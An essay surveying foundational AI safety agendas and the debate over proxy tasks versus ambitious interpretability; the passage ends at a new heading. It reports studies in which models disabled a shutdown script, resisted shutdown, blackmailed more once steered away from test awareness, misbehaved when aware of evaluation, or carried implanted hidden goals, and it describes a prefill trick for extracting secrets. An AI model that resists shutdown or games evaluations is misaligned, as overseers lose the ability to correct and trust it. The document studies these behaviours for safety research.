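# Judging theories of change for foundational research in AI safety

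## Foundational safety research and its theories of change

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing large harms that nobody intended. Most of it deals with existing models. Researchers test a model for bad behaviour, train the behaviour away, or build a monitor to catch it. A smaller part aims at basic understanding. Its researchers ask why a neural network learns one thing from its training data and not another, what it would mean for a machine to have a goal, or what inside a trained network produces the behaviour users see. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts through repeated small corrections.) A research programme aimed at basic understanding is a *foundational agenda* if its benefit for safety depends on later work by other people.

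Researchers have to choose topics, and funders have to choose researchers, years before the work makes any AI system safer, if it ever does. They therefore judge the agenda's *theory of change*, a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to the outcome it should bring about.

### A term from programme evaluation

The phrase "theory of change" comes from people who evaluate social programmes. According to the short history *TOC Origins*, it is hard to say who used it first, but the American evaluation researcher Carol Weiss popularised it in 1995. She was writing about neighbourhood anti-poverty initiatives in the United States. Their designers seldom spelled out how the activities would reduce poverty, so evaluators did not know what to measure along the way.

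One example in Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. Weiss breaks the simple theory that teaching trainees skills will get them jobs into fifteen "micro-steps". The training has to be accessible, young people have to hear of it, sign up and keep attending, the teaching has to be good, jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay in those jobs. Any of these steps can fail, and Weiss reports that even the best programmes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. If each of fifteen steps has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds about one time in five, which makes the small effect less surprising. When the steps are written down, an evaluator of a disappointing programme can find out which one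 failed.

Connell and Kubisch (1998), in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, asked that a theory of change be plausible, doable and testable. They found that communities agreed easily on a long-term goal, which was usually too broad for anyone to object to, and could describe what they would do first, but struggled to specify the steps in between. When asked about the fifth year, people commonly answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you." Connell and Kubisch add that participants and evaluators are quite good at explaining afterwards why something worked, which is a different skill from saying in advance how it will. Theories of change for AI safety research also tend to be vague about the intermediate steps.

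### One chain, link by link

A mathematician might hope to help developers catch dangerous tendencies while a model is still in training. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), contains a version of this hope. If researchers could forecast when a model is likely to start scheming against its developers, the developers could intervene before it does harm and before they have spent the money to train it. The chain might run as follows.

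1. *Theorem.* Mathematicians prove that, under stated assumptions, some quantity computed from a network's weights shifts when training carries the network from one way of solving its task to another.
2. *Prediction about real networks.* Experimenters find the same shift in networks that people actually train, which break many of the assumptions, and find that it comes before the change in behaviour and not after.
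3. *Usable method.* Engineers build a monitor on it that is cheap enough to run throughout the training of a large model. They also know what to do when the alarm goes, such as changing the data.
4. *Adoption.* A company training a *frontier model* (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) installs the monitor and acts on it, including when acting on it means throwing away weeks of training.
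5. *Lower risk.* The behaviour that the monitor catches would have done serious harm, and no other check would have caught it.

Different people have the evidence for different links in a theory of change. A referee can check a theorem, but only someone inside an AI developer knows much about whether the developer adopted the result, and nobody may ever know for sure whether it prevented harm.

Feedback on the whole chain therefore comes late. Someone who proves the theorem this year may wait a decade to learn whether the monitor was useful, and by then the models that made it important may be obsolete.

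The links are also conditional on one another. A prediction that holds only in small networks still counts as a success at the second link, but it lowers the odds at the third. And a chain with four excellent links and one that never holds delivers nothing by that route, so the quality of an agenda's mathematics cannot settle its value to safety. (It may still deliver something by another route. Plenty of research turns out useful to people its authors never had in mind, which is a real consideration and also a very convenient one.)

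Failure can also look like slow progress. An observer who sees five years of theorems and no usable method can't tell from that record whether the method is ten years away or impossible. The researchers may not be able to tell either, and they have a strong incentive to interpret the ambiguity favorably.

### Three families of agenda

The most convenient overview of the field is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which gives most agendas a short entry with a theory of change, the standing critiques and an estimate of the full-time staff. The entries are rough, since the compilers are not specialists in most of the topics and spent about two hours on each one. A reader commenting on the review found that an entry unrelated to the agendas below listed real papers under invented titles. The staff estimates still show the relative sizes of the agendas. Arb Research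 estimates that more than 500 people work on improving models by adjusting their outputs, and between one and ten on each of several agendas discussed below.

*Learning theory* is the mathematical study of what a learning system will learn from given data, and why. It matters for safety because training data fix a model's behaviour only on the inputs they contain. Infinitely many functions fit the same data but differ on other inputs, and the biases of the training process determine which of them the network learns. Older learning theory gave guarantees for simple models, but neural networks perform better on new data than those guarantees can explain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls for a successor modelled on physics, a "mechanics" of learning that predicts coarse quantities such as a network's performance and whose major claims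 can be tested by experiment. The paper argues briefly that such a theory would help safety by identifying the variables that matter in a large model, so that regulators and developers could describe what they oversee. It would also support interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The paper concedes that theory currently plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning, and *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a response to it, suggests that all but three or four groups of independent safety researchers gave up on such a theory long ago.

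*Singular learning theory* is the branch with the most explicit account of how it would improve safety. It describes learning in models, including neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Its supporters expect the structures that form in a network during training to leave measurable traces, for instance in the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the solution the network has reached. They hope to use these traces to predict when a dangerous capability will emerge and to intervene early. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares present-day AI with the steam engine, which engineers needed a science to make safe. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work in the area its entry covers, which includes singular learning theory.

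*Agent foundations* is the mathematical and philosophical study of agency, goals, reasoning and decision, and its results should hold for any kind of AI, not only neural networks. Researchers ask whether a system could rewrite itself and keep its goals, whether two minds that learn about the same world form concepts that each could translate into the other's, and whether one can specify an agent that is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. (The "Learning-Theoretic Agenda", on which Arb Research counts three people, belongs here in spite of its name, because it seeks a mathematical theory of agents.) Supporters hope that a rigorous account of agents will lead to proofs of what is impossible and what any safe agent would need, and eventually to architectures that stay safe when they reflect on themselves. Much depends on how long that last step takes.

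In *How theory can help AI safety*, researchers at Dovetail, an agent foundations group, admit that it is very hard to see how a paper on category theory, a highly abstract branch of mathematics, would change what programmers at OpenAI type. They mostly expect theory to help engineers in the way complexity theory helps programmers, rather than by giving them a number. A programmer who learns that a problem has no fast exact solution stops looking for one and settles for an approximation. Similarly, a proof that some training strategy yields corrigible agents with non-zero probability could help developers decide where to look, and further work could refine it into advice about training code. This is a reasonable account of how theory guides people, but it relies on the further work for most of the progress from proof to usable advice.

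Most interpretability researchers look inside a network for parts whose function a person can recognise. *Mathematical interpretability* has the stricter aim of finding formal explanations of a network's behaviour from which one can calculate that behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the main group pursuing it, and a large part of its motive is to address rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion runs, testers would need on the order of a billion runs to expect to see it once. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, describes how ARC hopes to solve this problem. ARC would watch training and record structure as it forms in the weights, then use that record to improve an estimator, a procedure that works out how a network behaves without extrapolating from samples of its outputs. The estimator would calculate how often the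 model is likely to cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until that figure was acceptably small.

The current mathematics centres on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every architecture has some estimator of this kind that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. Much of the other work has yet to be done. ARC has spent very little time on real-world input data, and lately it has spent very little on what exactly a model should be aligned to. The author also doubts that anyone at ARC can yet specify how to detect a model that gets good results for the wrong reasons.

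### What can count as evidence before the payoff

Nobody can wait for the final step of a theory of change before judging it, so the debate depends on evidence from earlier steps. Three tests come up often.

An *intermediate milestone* is a result short of the final goal that should change one's estimate of whether researchers will reach the goal. A run of published theorems is not a milestone if a doomed agenda would have produced the same run. The ARC post comes closer to providing one. On the problem of identifying structure in weights, it says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag. Either outcome should change the estimate, but without a date it is hard to say when the failure has continued for long enough.

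*Predictive validation* means testing a theory on systems it was not fitted to, using predictions made before the measurement. AISI complains that most explanations of why language models fail on unfamiliar inputs are stories told after the fact, and says that safety needs a quantitative theory that could have predicted the failure. Learning theorists are well placed to meet this demand because, as Simon and colleagues point out, experimenters can record every weight and every step of training. Predictive validation is harder in agent foundations, because the agents in its theorems are idealisations and it is often unclear which existing system would be a fair test.

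A *path to use* is an account of who would apply a result, in what form, and what they would give up to do so. These sacrifices include the alignment tax, which is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to get the safer system. A theory can do very well on prediction and still lack a workable path to use. For example, a measure that perfectly forecasts a change in a model's behaviour would pass predictive validation, but no developer would use it if evaluating it took as much computing power as the training run itself.

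### The general calculation, and three views of it

One can put the whole chain into a single expression:

expected reduction in risk = (chance of success in time) × (chance of adoption, given success) × (reduction in risk, given adoption) × (share of that reduction that would not have happened anyway)

"In time" means before the arrival of the AI systems that people need the result for. The last factor covers the possibility that another group, or AI systems doing research, would have reached the same result soon enough without this agenda. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, gives rough figures for part of this calculation in *Returning to ARC* (2026), including adoption in the effect of success.

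The factors depend on each other. A method that arrives at the last moment is less likely to be adopted than if it had arrived two years earlier. The third factor also may not be positive. Simon and colleagues list better performance for the same computing power among the benefits of their theory, and faster progress in AI could add to the risk that the theory would help control.

Most people would accept the expression itself but disagree about whether anyone can estimate its factors for research at this stage, and about what to do if nobody can. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue that it is too easy to do research without making real progress, so researchers should test themselves on a *proxy task*, a measurable task on which they believe performance tracks progress toward the larger goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025)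 argues that a full understanding of neural networks is worth pursuing even where less ambitious work has more immediate value, because it can make working out what is going on much easier. Christiano treats an agenda as a gamble whose odds one can estimate, and argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, enough of them would succeed to reduce the risk greatly.

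## The view that research must show progress on a concrete safety task

The fullest case for this view comes from people who first tried the alternative. The guiding aim of Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to be the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, like recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped this aim, partly because progress towards it, including the team's own, had been disappointing.

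The team starts from the premise that a satisfying idea may be false, or true but useless for safety, and that researchers without empirical feedback may take years to notice. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five in case artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives that soon. But it would want short feedback loops even if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks long-run progress mostly consists of shorter steps, which researchers complete faster with feedback. This second argument matters more for foundational agendas because it also applies if AGI arrives later.

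### From a distant goal to a task for this month

A project starts from a theory of change, which the team uses to pick a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would leave the world better prepared for AGI. North Stars usually concern future models, which nobody can study yet, so the team then looks for a proxy task on an existing model. Success on this task should change the researchers' minds about how close they are to the North Star. For example, developers need to know how a model will behave once it is in use, so one North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to take a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour.

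Researchers then try existing methods, starting with those that take the least effort, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). They might train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads some property from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input). Or they might try *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in one direction. They design a new method only when these have failed.

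Other projects begin with curiosity and have a time limit. The team aims for two weeks, or longer where experiments are slow. When the time is up, the researchers look for an objective task that confirms their apparent finding. If they can't find one, they move on or extend the deadline once. The task can be as small as correctly predicting the effect of an intervention, but it shouldn't be defined purely in interpretability's own terms. For example, showing that a vector made from prompts about testing causes a model to blackmail people more often is better evidence than finding an internal component that appears on inspection to represent testing.

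### A worked proxy task: finding a hidden goal

Suppose the theory of change is to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers, and the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy task, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden goal by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen data. A second group, who do not know the goal, then tries to find it. Researchers call a model altered in this way to study a bad property a *model organism*. Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind. Nanda's team likes it because there is a known right answer, and because finding it seems to require some understanding of what is happening in the model.

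That last part is less certain than it looks. The investigators also received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were the obviously suspicious ones used for fine-tuning, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for odd text. The team says it is highly unclear whether this would work in a real case. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning produces geometrically concentrated behavioural changes, so an auditor can isolate an implanted behaviour by keeping only the dominant direction of the change in the weights. A goal that developed over the whole of a model's training might also lack this concentrated trace. Success on the task still has some value, but part of the score may reflect how the goal was implanted.

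### What sparse autoencoders failed to do

The team's own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did a lot to change its mind. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for a concept a person could recognise, such as mentions of living rooms. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately they could rebuild the original activations from a small number of latents. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what the improvement meant. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the December post, Nanda expressed doubt about having learned much in the first half of 2024.

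In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals). They expected a probe built from a few SAE latents to pick up the real concept rather than accidental patterns, and so to do better than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar data. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. A linear probe on the raw activations scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on a single latent could not even fit the training set. Probes on around twenty latents could, but contrary to the team's prediction, they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data.

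One task might have been a bad choice, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets, including one on whether a headline made the front page. The researchers asked whether a practitioner who picks whichever of five standard kinds of probe does best on validation data would benefit from having SAE probes as another option. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would pick the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and do very slightly worse on average. Adding SAE probes also gave no average gain when the data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, conditions in which the researchers thought SAEs might have an edge. On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE probes often generalised worse than plain logistic regression.

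Smith and colleagues were unsure how much this should count against SAEs. In hindsight they doubted that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at their task, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple function of a few concepts. Their SAEs had also helped the linear probes. By inspecting latents, the team noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and it cleaned up such patterns before training any of the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, could make similar diagnoses with simpler tools. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs are good for finding things nobody was looking for but poor when the researcher already knows the concept. They cut back their SAE research because the field's very large investment had made most sense in the hope that SAEs would transform interpretability, which now looked unlikely.

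This seems a fair reading of the results, but they support the wider view less directly than they might seem to. SAE researchers did have a metric, reconstruction loss, and they improved it for a year, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that it may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. The episode therefore illustrates the risk of a bad proxy at least as much as the risk of having none. Nanda's team would answer that this is why it wants a North Star as well as a metric.

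### Two cases where simple methods were enough

When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference in activations between contrasting prompts, along the lines of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better, despite all the work put into them. One worry is that the vector also carried something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it may have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. Nanda's team doubts this but lists it as a confounder to check.

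The second case comes from the team's own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a command line and had been warned that it would be shut down when it requested the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it complied every time. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with that wording, so confusion explains Gemini's behaviour better than it explains shutdown resistance in general.

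The Sonnet case is the favourite example of Nanda's team, but it is much better evidence for simple methods and interesting models than for choosing the proxy task first. It began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda's team reports all this itself, and replies that Lindsey's group has early access to new models and unusually good taste, and that most researchers have neither. That may be true, but it doesn't make the Sonnet case stronger evidence for starting with a proxy task.

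### What the view allows to basic science

The team accepts that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration and thinks some fraction of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. Its argument concerns where an additional researcher should work. Many researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work most, so the team thinks there is probably too much of it already. This could be right within interpretability, although the team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Across AI safety as a whole, Arb Research's estimates of how many people work on the foundational agendas give little sign of an excess.

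A project that aims only at understanding can pass the test if it yields a prediction that could fail. In one such project that the team supervised, students using SAEs came across latents that seemed to be active only when the model could recall facts about the person or thing mentioned. If that was right, steering with those latents should change whether the model attempts an answer. Steering did change this, making the model invent answers where it would have responded "I don't know", or respond "I don't know" to simple questions.

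These terms are harder for foundational agendas to meet than they sound. The team says it would be delighted if singular learning theory produced a complex method that verifiably worked. But it holds work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because the quirks of these models may not carry over to frontier models. Early theoretical work often has to start with such models. When the available proxies are very poor, the team usually advises waiting for more capable models. That advice doesn't help agent foundations much, because more capable models may not make the test any fairer for that field.

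The Google DeepMind team also avoids theories of change that require high-confidence explanations. In its companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, the team prefers "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means gathering evidence about one suspicious act instead of trying to prove a model safe. ARC hopes to calculate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, which requires far more complete explanations.

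A reader of the December post suggested exempting a project from the need for a proxy task if its researchers could explain both why a proxy is hard to find and why the work is worth doing anyway. The reply was that this seemed reasonable but a high bar. In an older dialogue with Nanda, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant set a looser condition, asking for either improved performance on some task or a clear argument that the research would eventually be useful. Most foundational agendas would have to rely on such an argument.

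### Where a proxy can mislead

The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get full marks on a benchmark and still miss every strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, identifies this as the risk that runs through the whole framework: the harder researchers optimise a proxy, the further it is likely to drift from the North Star. The team's remedy is to keep attacking its own proxies, test them on different data, and replace any that stop tracking the goal. This is sensible, but deciding when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal takes the same fallible judgement that the proxy was supposed to check.

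The proxy for evaluation awareness has already needed correcting. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026) reports that Gemini sometimes takes undesired actions even while reasoning that its environment is contrived, and that this reasoning can make such actions more common. Gemini tends to treat the test as a puzzle that calls for unconventional solutions, like a hacking competition, or as a simulation without consequences. Suppressing awareness might therefore raise the measured rate of misbehaviour in one model and lower it in another, so a change in the rate isn't enough by itself to tell whether the suppression worked. Researchers in the pragmatic programme found this problem with their own central example in roughly half a year, which counts in the programme's favour.

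The complaint that proxy tasks favour whatever today's models make measurable is harder to answer. One effective way to extract a secret from a current model is to force its answer to begin with words like "My secret plan is". A commenter on the December post expects smarter models to see through this, and would rather test such methods on model organisms that know about the trick. According to the reply, model organisms are acceptable for testing one specific expected behaviour, but real models are preferable where they show the problem. That doesn't help with problems that no current model shows, such as deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. The team thinks detecting such deception is extremely important, but difficult to work on productively until people know what those models will look like. If the necessary theory takes longer to develop than the models take to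 arrive, waiting until then guarantees that the theory will be late.

### Whether metrics displace understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that interpretability research is judged both by whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and by whether a chosen metric improved. Both matter, but improvement on a metric is easier to see, so it ends up determining which lines of research continue. People who study a model's internals must then do that extra work while competing against methods that ignore the internals. As a result, research continues if it beats the baseline, whether or not it taught anyone anything.

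Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, a method Anthropic announced in May 2026, in which a language model translates activations into readable text. Anthropic warns that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the translator could describe structure that isn't there. The example is weaker than Yogesh's argument, because a translator with that second flaw would be bad for monitoring as well as for explanation, and a well-chosen task should expose the flaw.

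Nanda's team also has an answer to the argument in its stated standards. Projects that claim to offer a better method need strong baselines, while those that claim to explain something mainly need non-trivial predictions that come true. In one explanatory project the team supervised, the researchers predicted that training a model to reason mostly teaches it when to use habits it already has, such as going back to correct itself. To test this, they let the version without reasoning training write the answers and used the trained version only to decide when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

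In practice the line is less firm. The team thinks that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are about method, because insights into models far from future systems are rarely directly useful. It says that the work on what models know they know mattered more as evidence that SAEs are a useful discovery tool than for what it revealed about hallucination. This is close to what Yogesh fears, but it is defensible if the facts about today's models will soon be out of date. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether any facts about neural networks last.

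### What the programme has produced since

Google DeepMind (2025) still released a new open suite of interpretability tools less than three weeks after the December post. In mid-2026 the team began a series of short reports, listed in Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, on subjects such as which stage of training gives Gemini its safety properties.

*Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a Google DeepMind report on finding unexpected differences between two models, tests the approach best. The method is simple. A language model acts as auditor, writes its own prompts, compares the two models' answers over at most ten rounds, and reports a difference or says that it found none. It never looks at activations. Fifty runs on each pair of real models found differences that held up in spot checks. Asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always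 wrote about a man and often called him Elias Thorne, while its predecessor varied both sex and name. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro added them only when the user mentioned self-harm. The auditor seldom reported a difference between identical models, and it often found odd behaviours that the team had produced with hidden instructions.

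The team then tried it on a model organism fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The auditor reported several differences that seemed to be true, such as shorter and plainer answers, but it missed the assumption about the user's gender. The team blames the model organism, because the fine-tuning had also changed the model in more noticeable ways, and the spot checks support this. But a developer searching a real model for a hidden goal may well have to find one important difference among many true ones too. And if researchers can decide after a failure that the proxy was at fault, the proxy is a weaker check on their work than the December post promised. They would need to say beforehand which result would count against the method.

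Other work from 2026 has strengthened the case for trying simple things first. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026), also co-authored by Nanda, found that simple methods based on language models could compete with SAEs at describing how two models differ. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* (2026) tackles the Sonnet problem by training models to help evaluators form accurate beliefs about them. In several experiments, this training closed 70–100% of the gap between behaviour under test and behaviour in use.

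None of this yet matches the Sonnet audit, where a method changed what a developer knew about a frontier model before release. Another team produced that result before the December post. Google DeepMind calls its diffing agents a proof of concept and mainly recommends that future work optimise them for solving some real problem.

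## The view that understanding must come first

Some researchers think the Google DeepMind team's standard would have ruled out most of the science they admire. They have three independent reasons. Some argue from history that nobody could have written a theory of change for great discoveries in advance. Supporters of ambitious interpretability say that an explanation of a model settles questions its behaviour leaves open, and may still hold for later models. Agent foundations researchers add that nobody can engineer safety into something they lack the concepts to describe.

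### Newton's missing theory of change

One commenter on the December post objected to the whole exercise. Thinking about theories of change and ten-year payoffs, the commenter wrote, steers people away from important science, which curiosity often drives. Imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world. Then imagine them trying before they had the theory, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. A comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique of the field, makes the same argument with electricity, whose uses nobody could have described before knowing what it was, and with Galileo, who would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. (Galileo is an unlucky choice, since he spent years trying to sell governments a way of finding longitude at sea from the moons of Jupiter.)

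The historical claim is probably right for many of the biggest discoveries, but it supports a weaker conclusion than its supporters need. Suppose that no great discovery had a theory of change in advance, and that nine in ten dead ends also had none. Learning that an agenda lacks one then multiplies its odds of producing a great discovery by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so odds of one to a thousand become one to nine hundred. History therefore gives good reason not to reject an agenda merely for lacking a theory of change, but it barely helps anyone choose among the many agendas that lack one.

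An anonymous critic makes a related point about mathematics in the long discussion under Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay defending that field. People hear about the abstract mathematics that later turned out to be useful, because it makes a good story, but not about the far larger amount that didn't. Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments end up forgotten too, and that a base rate of success ignores how much the successes are worth. Aysja added that relativity, information theory and Turing machines owe a great deal to people sitting and thinking. The critic answered that such theories succeeded because scientists then checked them against experiments and threw out the ones that failed. Aysja is right about the expected value, which is a reason to fund some work of this kind but doesn't help a funder decide whose work to fund.

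The comparison also leaves out that Newton's theory passed demanding tests centuries before many of its uses. He had no plan for satellites, but his mechanics accounted for Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers already knew. Researchers who invoke Newton can reasonably decline to describe how their work will be used, but they still need to show that it explains something.

The commenter on the December post seems to accept something like this. Asked what kind of work was missing, the commenter said that it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it worked, people would know so in advance. These criteria are usable, though a young agenda can only promise to meet them. Another reply was that curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI, and so helped to create the danger. The commenter blamed deep learning's turn from understanding cognition towards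 measurable performance, but admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

### Looking inside the model

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* relies less on history. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a few bits of information, from which the programmer builds a picture that may be wrong. A debugger shows the program's internal state and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Seeing a model's internal state matters most for detecting scheming, because an honest model and one that is hiding something may pass the same tests.

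Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. A developer who has suppressed a bad behaviour needs to know why the fix works to have some idea of which changes would break it. There is some evidence that findings can carry over to different systems. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier, led to better state space models, which have a different architecture. But that finding improved performance, and an explanation of why a model is safe might not carry over as well.

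### The sparse-circuit experiment

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for Gao's case. The researchers trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on Python code, using a method meant to make them easier to understand than ordinary models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

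The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do it. It removed a part by freezing it at its average value over the training data. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. A sparse model could still do a task when everything outside the circuit was frozen, but did badly when only the circuit was frozen.

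The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end. Gao cites a well-known circuit from 2022, for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, that contained more than two dozen whole attention heads. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the earlier researchers had to work with an existing model.

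The circuit for brackets is more informative because it led to a prediction. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and treats an average above a threshold as a sign that one list is inside another. If the number of brackets stays the same, the average shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads). In a long enough nested list, the average should drop below the threshold, and the model should wrongly close with one bracket. The model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which the researchers had not analyzed.

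This counts as predictive validation, and few results in interpretability are as clean. A tester could have found the same failure without looking inside the model, but would have had to think to try long lists.

The result is also very small. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Even the bracket circuit would be hard to trace for someone who didn't know the task in advance. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. They also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes both problems as still open.

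Researchers are closing some of the smaller gaps. Gao conceded that neurons and connections picked at random were much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies sparse training to a model of about 416 million parameters, but sets at most 90% of the weights to zero. Any such result also depends heavily on what the researchers choose to extract and how they compare it.

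Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to get from these models to the ones that matter. One is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger ones. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, but only for a narrow subject such as deception. In an early trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close with the other mark. A second trial, on a different task, had a weaker effect.

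### Does the argument need full understanding?

Gao's stated goal is to understand neural networks fully, which the first commenter on his post thought unattainable. AI systems contain much of the detail of the world, and no person can hold it all in mind. Even answering one question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns the answer. Networks also show self-repair, in which other parts compensate when a researcher disables one, so an experiment on a single part can mislead. The commenter asked what makes the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic if its supporters settle for decent explanations with gaps. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* similarly concludes that interpretability's problems look no easier in kind than those of testing models from the outside.

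Another commenter answered that the two programmes differ in how much they could eventually achieve. A pragmatic method typically finds a signal of bad behaviour and trains the model against it, which rewards the model for hiding the signal. Deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause. On this view, an agenda is promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, even if it looks very limited now.

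Gao makes two claims, one stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that partial explanations show researchers where to look and what will break, and the bracket result supports it. Gao also claims that looking inside could distinguish an honest model from a scheming one when behaviour can't. Showing that a model is honest would take a nearly complete explanation, and nothing yet comes close. Gao offers a way to measure how far current methods fall short. They all score zero on the strictest metrics, so researchers can start with weaker ones and work up. But these metrics are mostly defined in interpretability's own terms, and Nanda's team distrusts metrics of that kind.

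### Making "optimisation" precise

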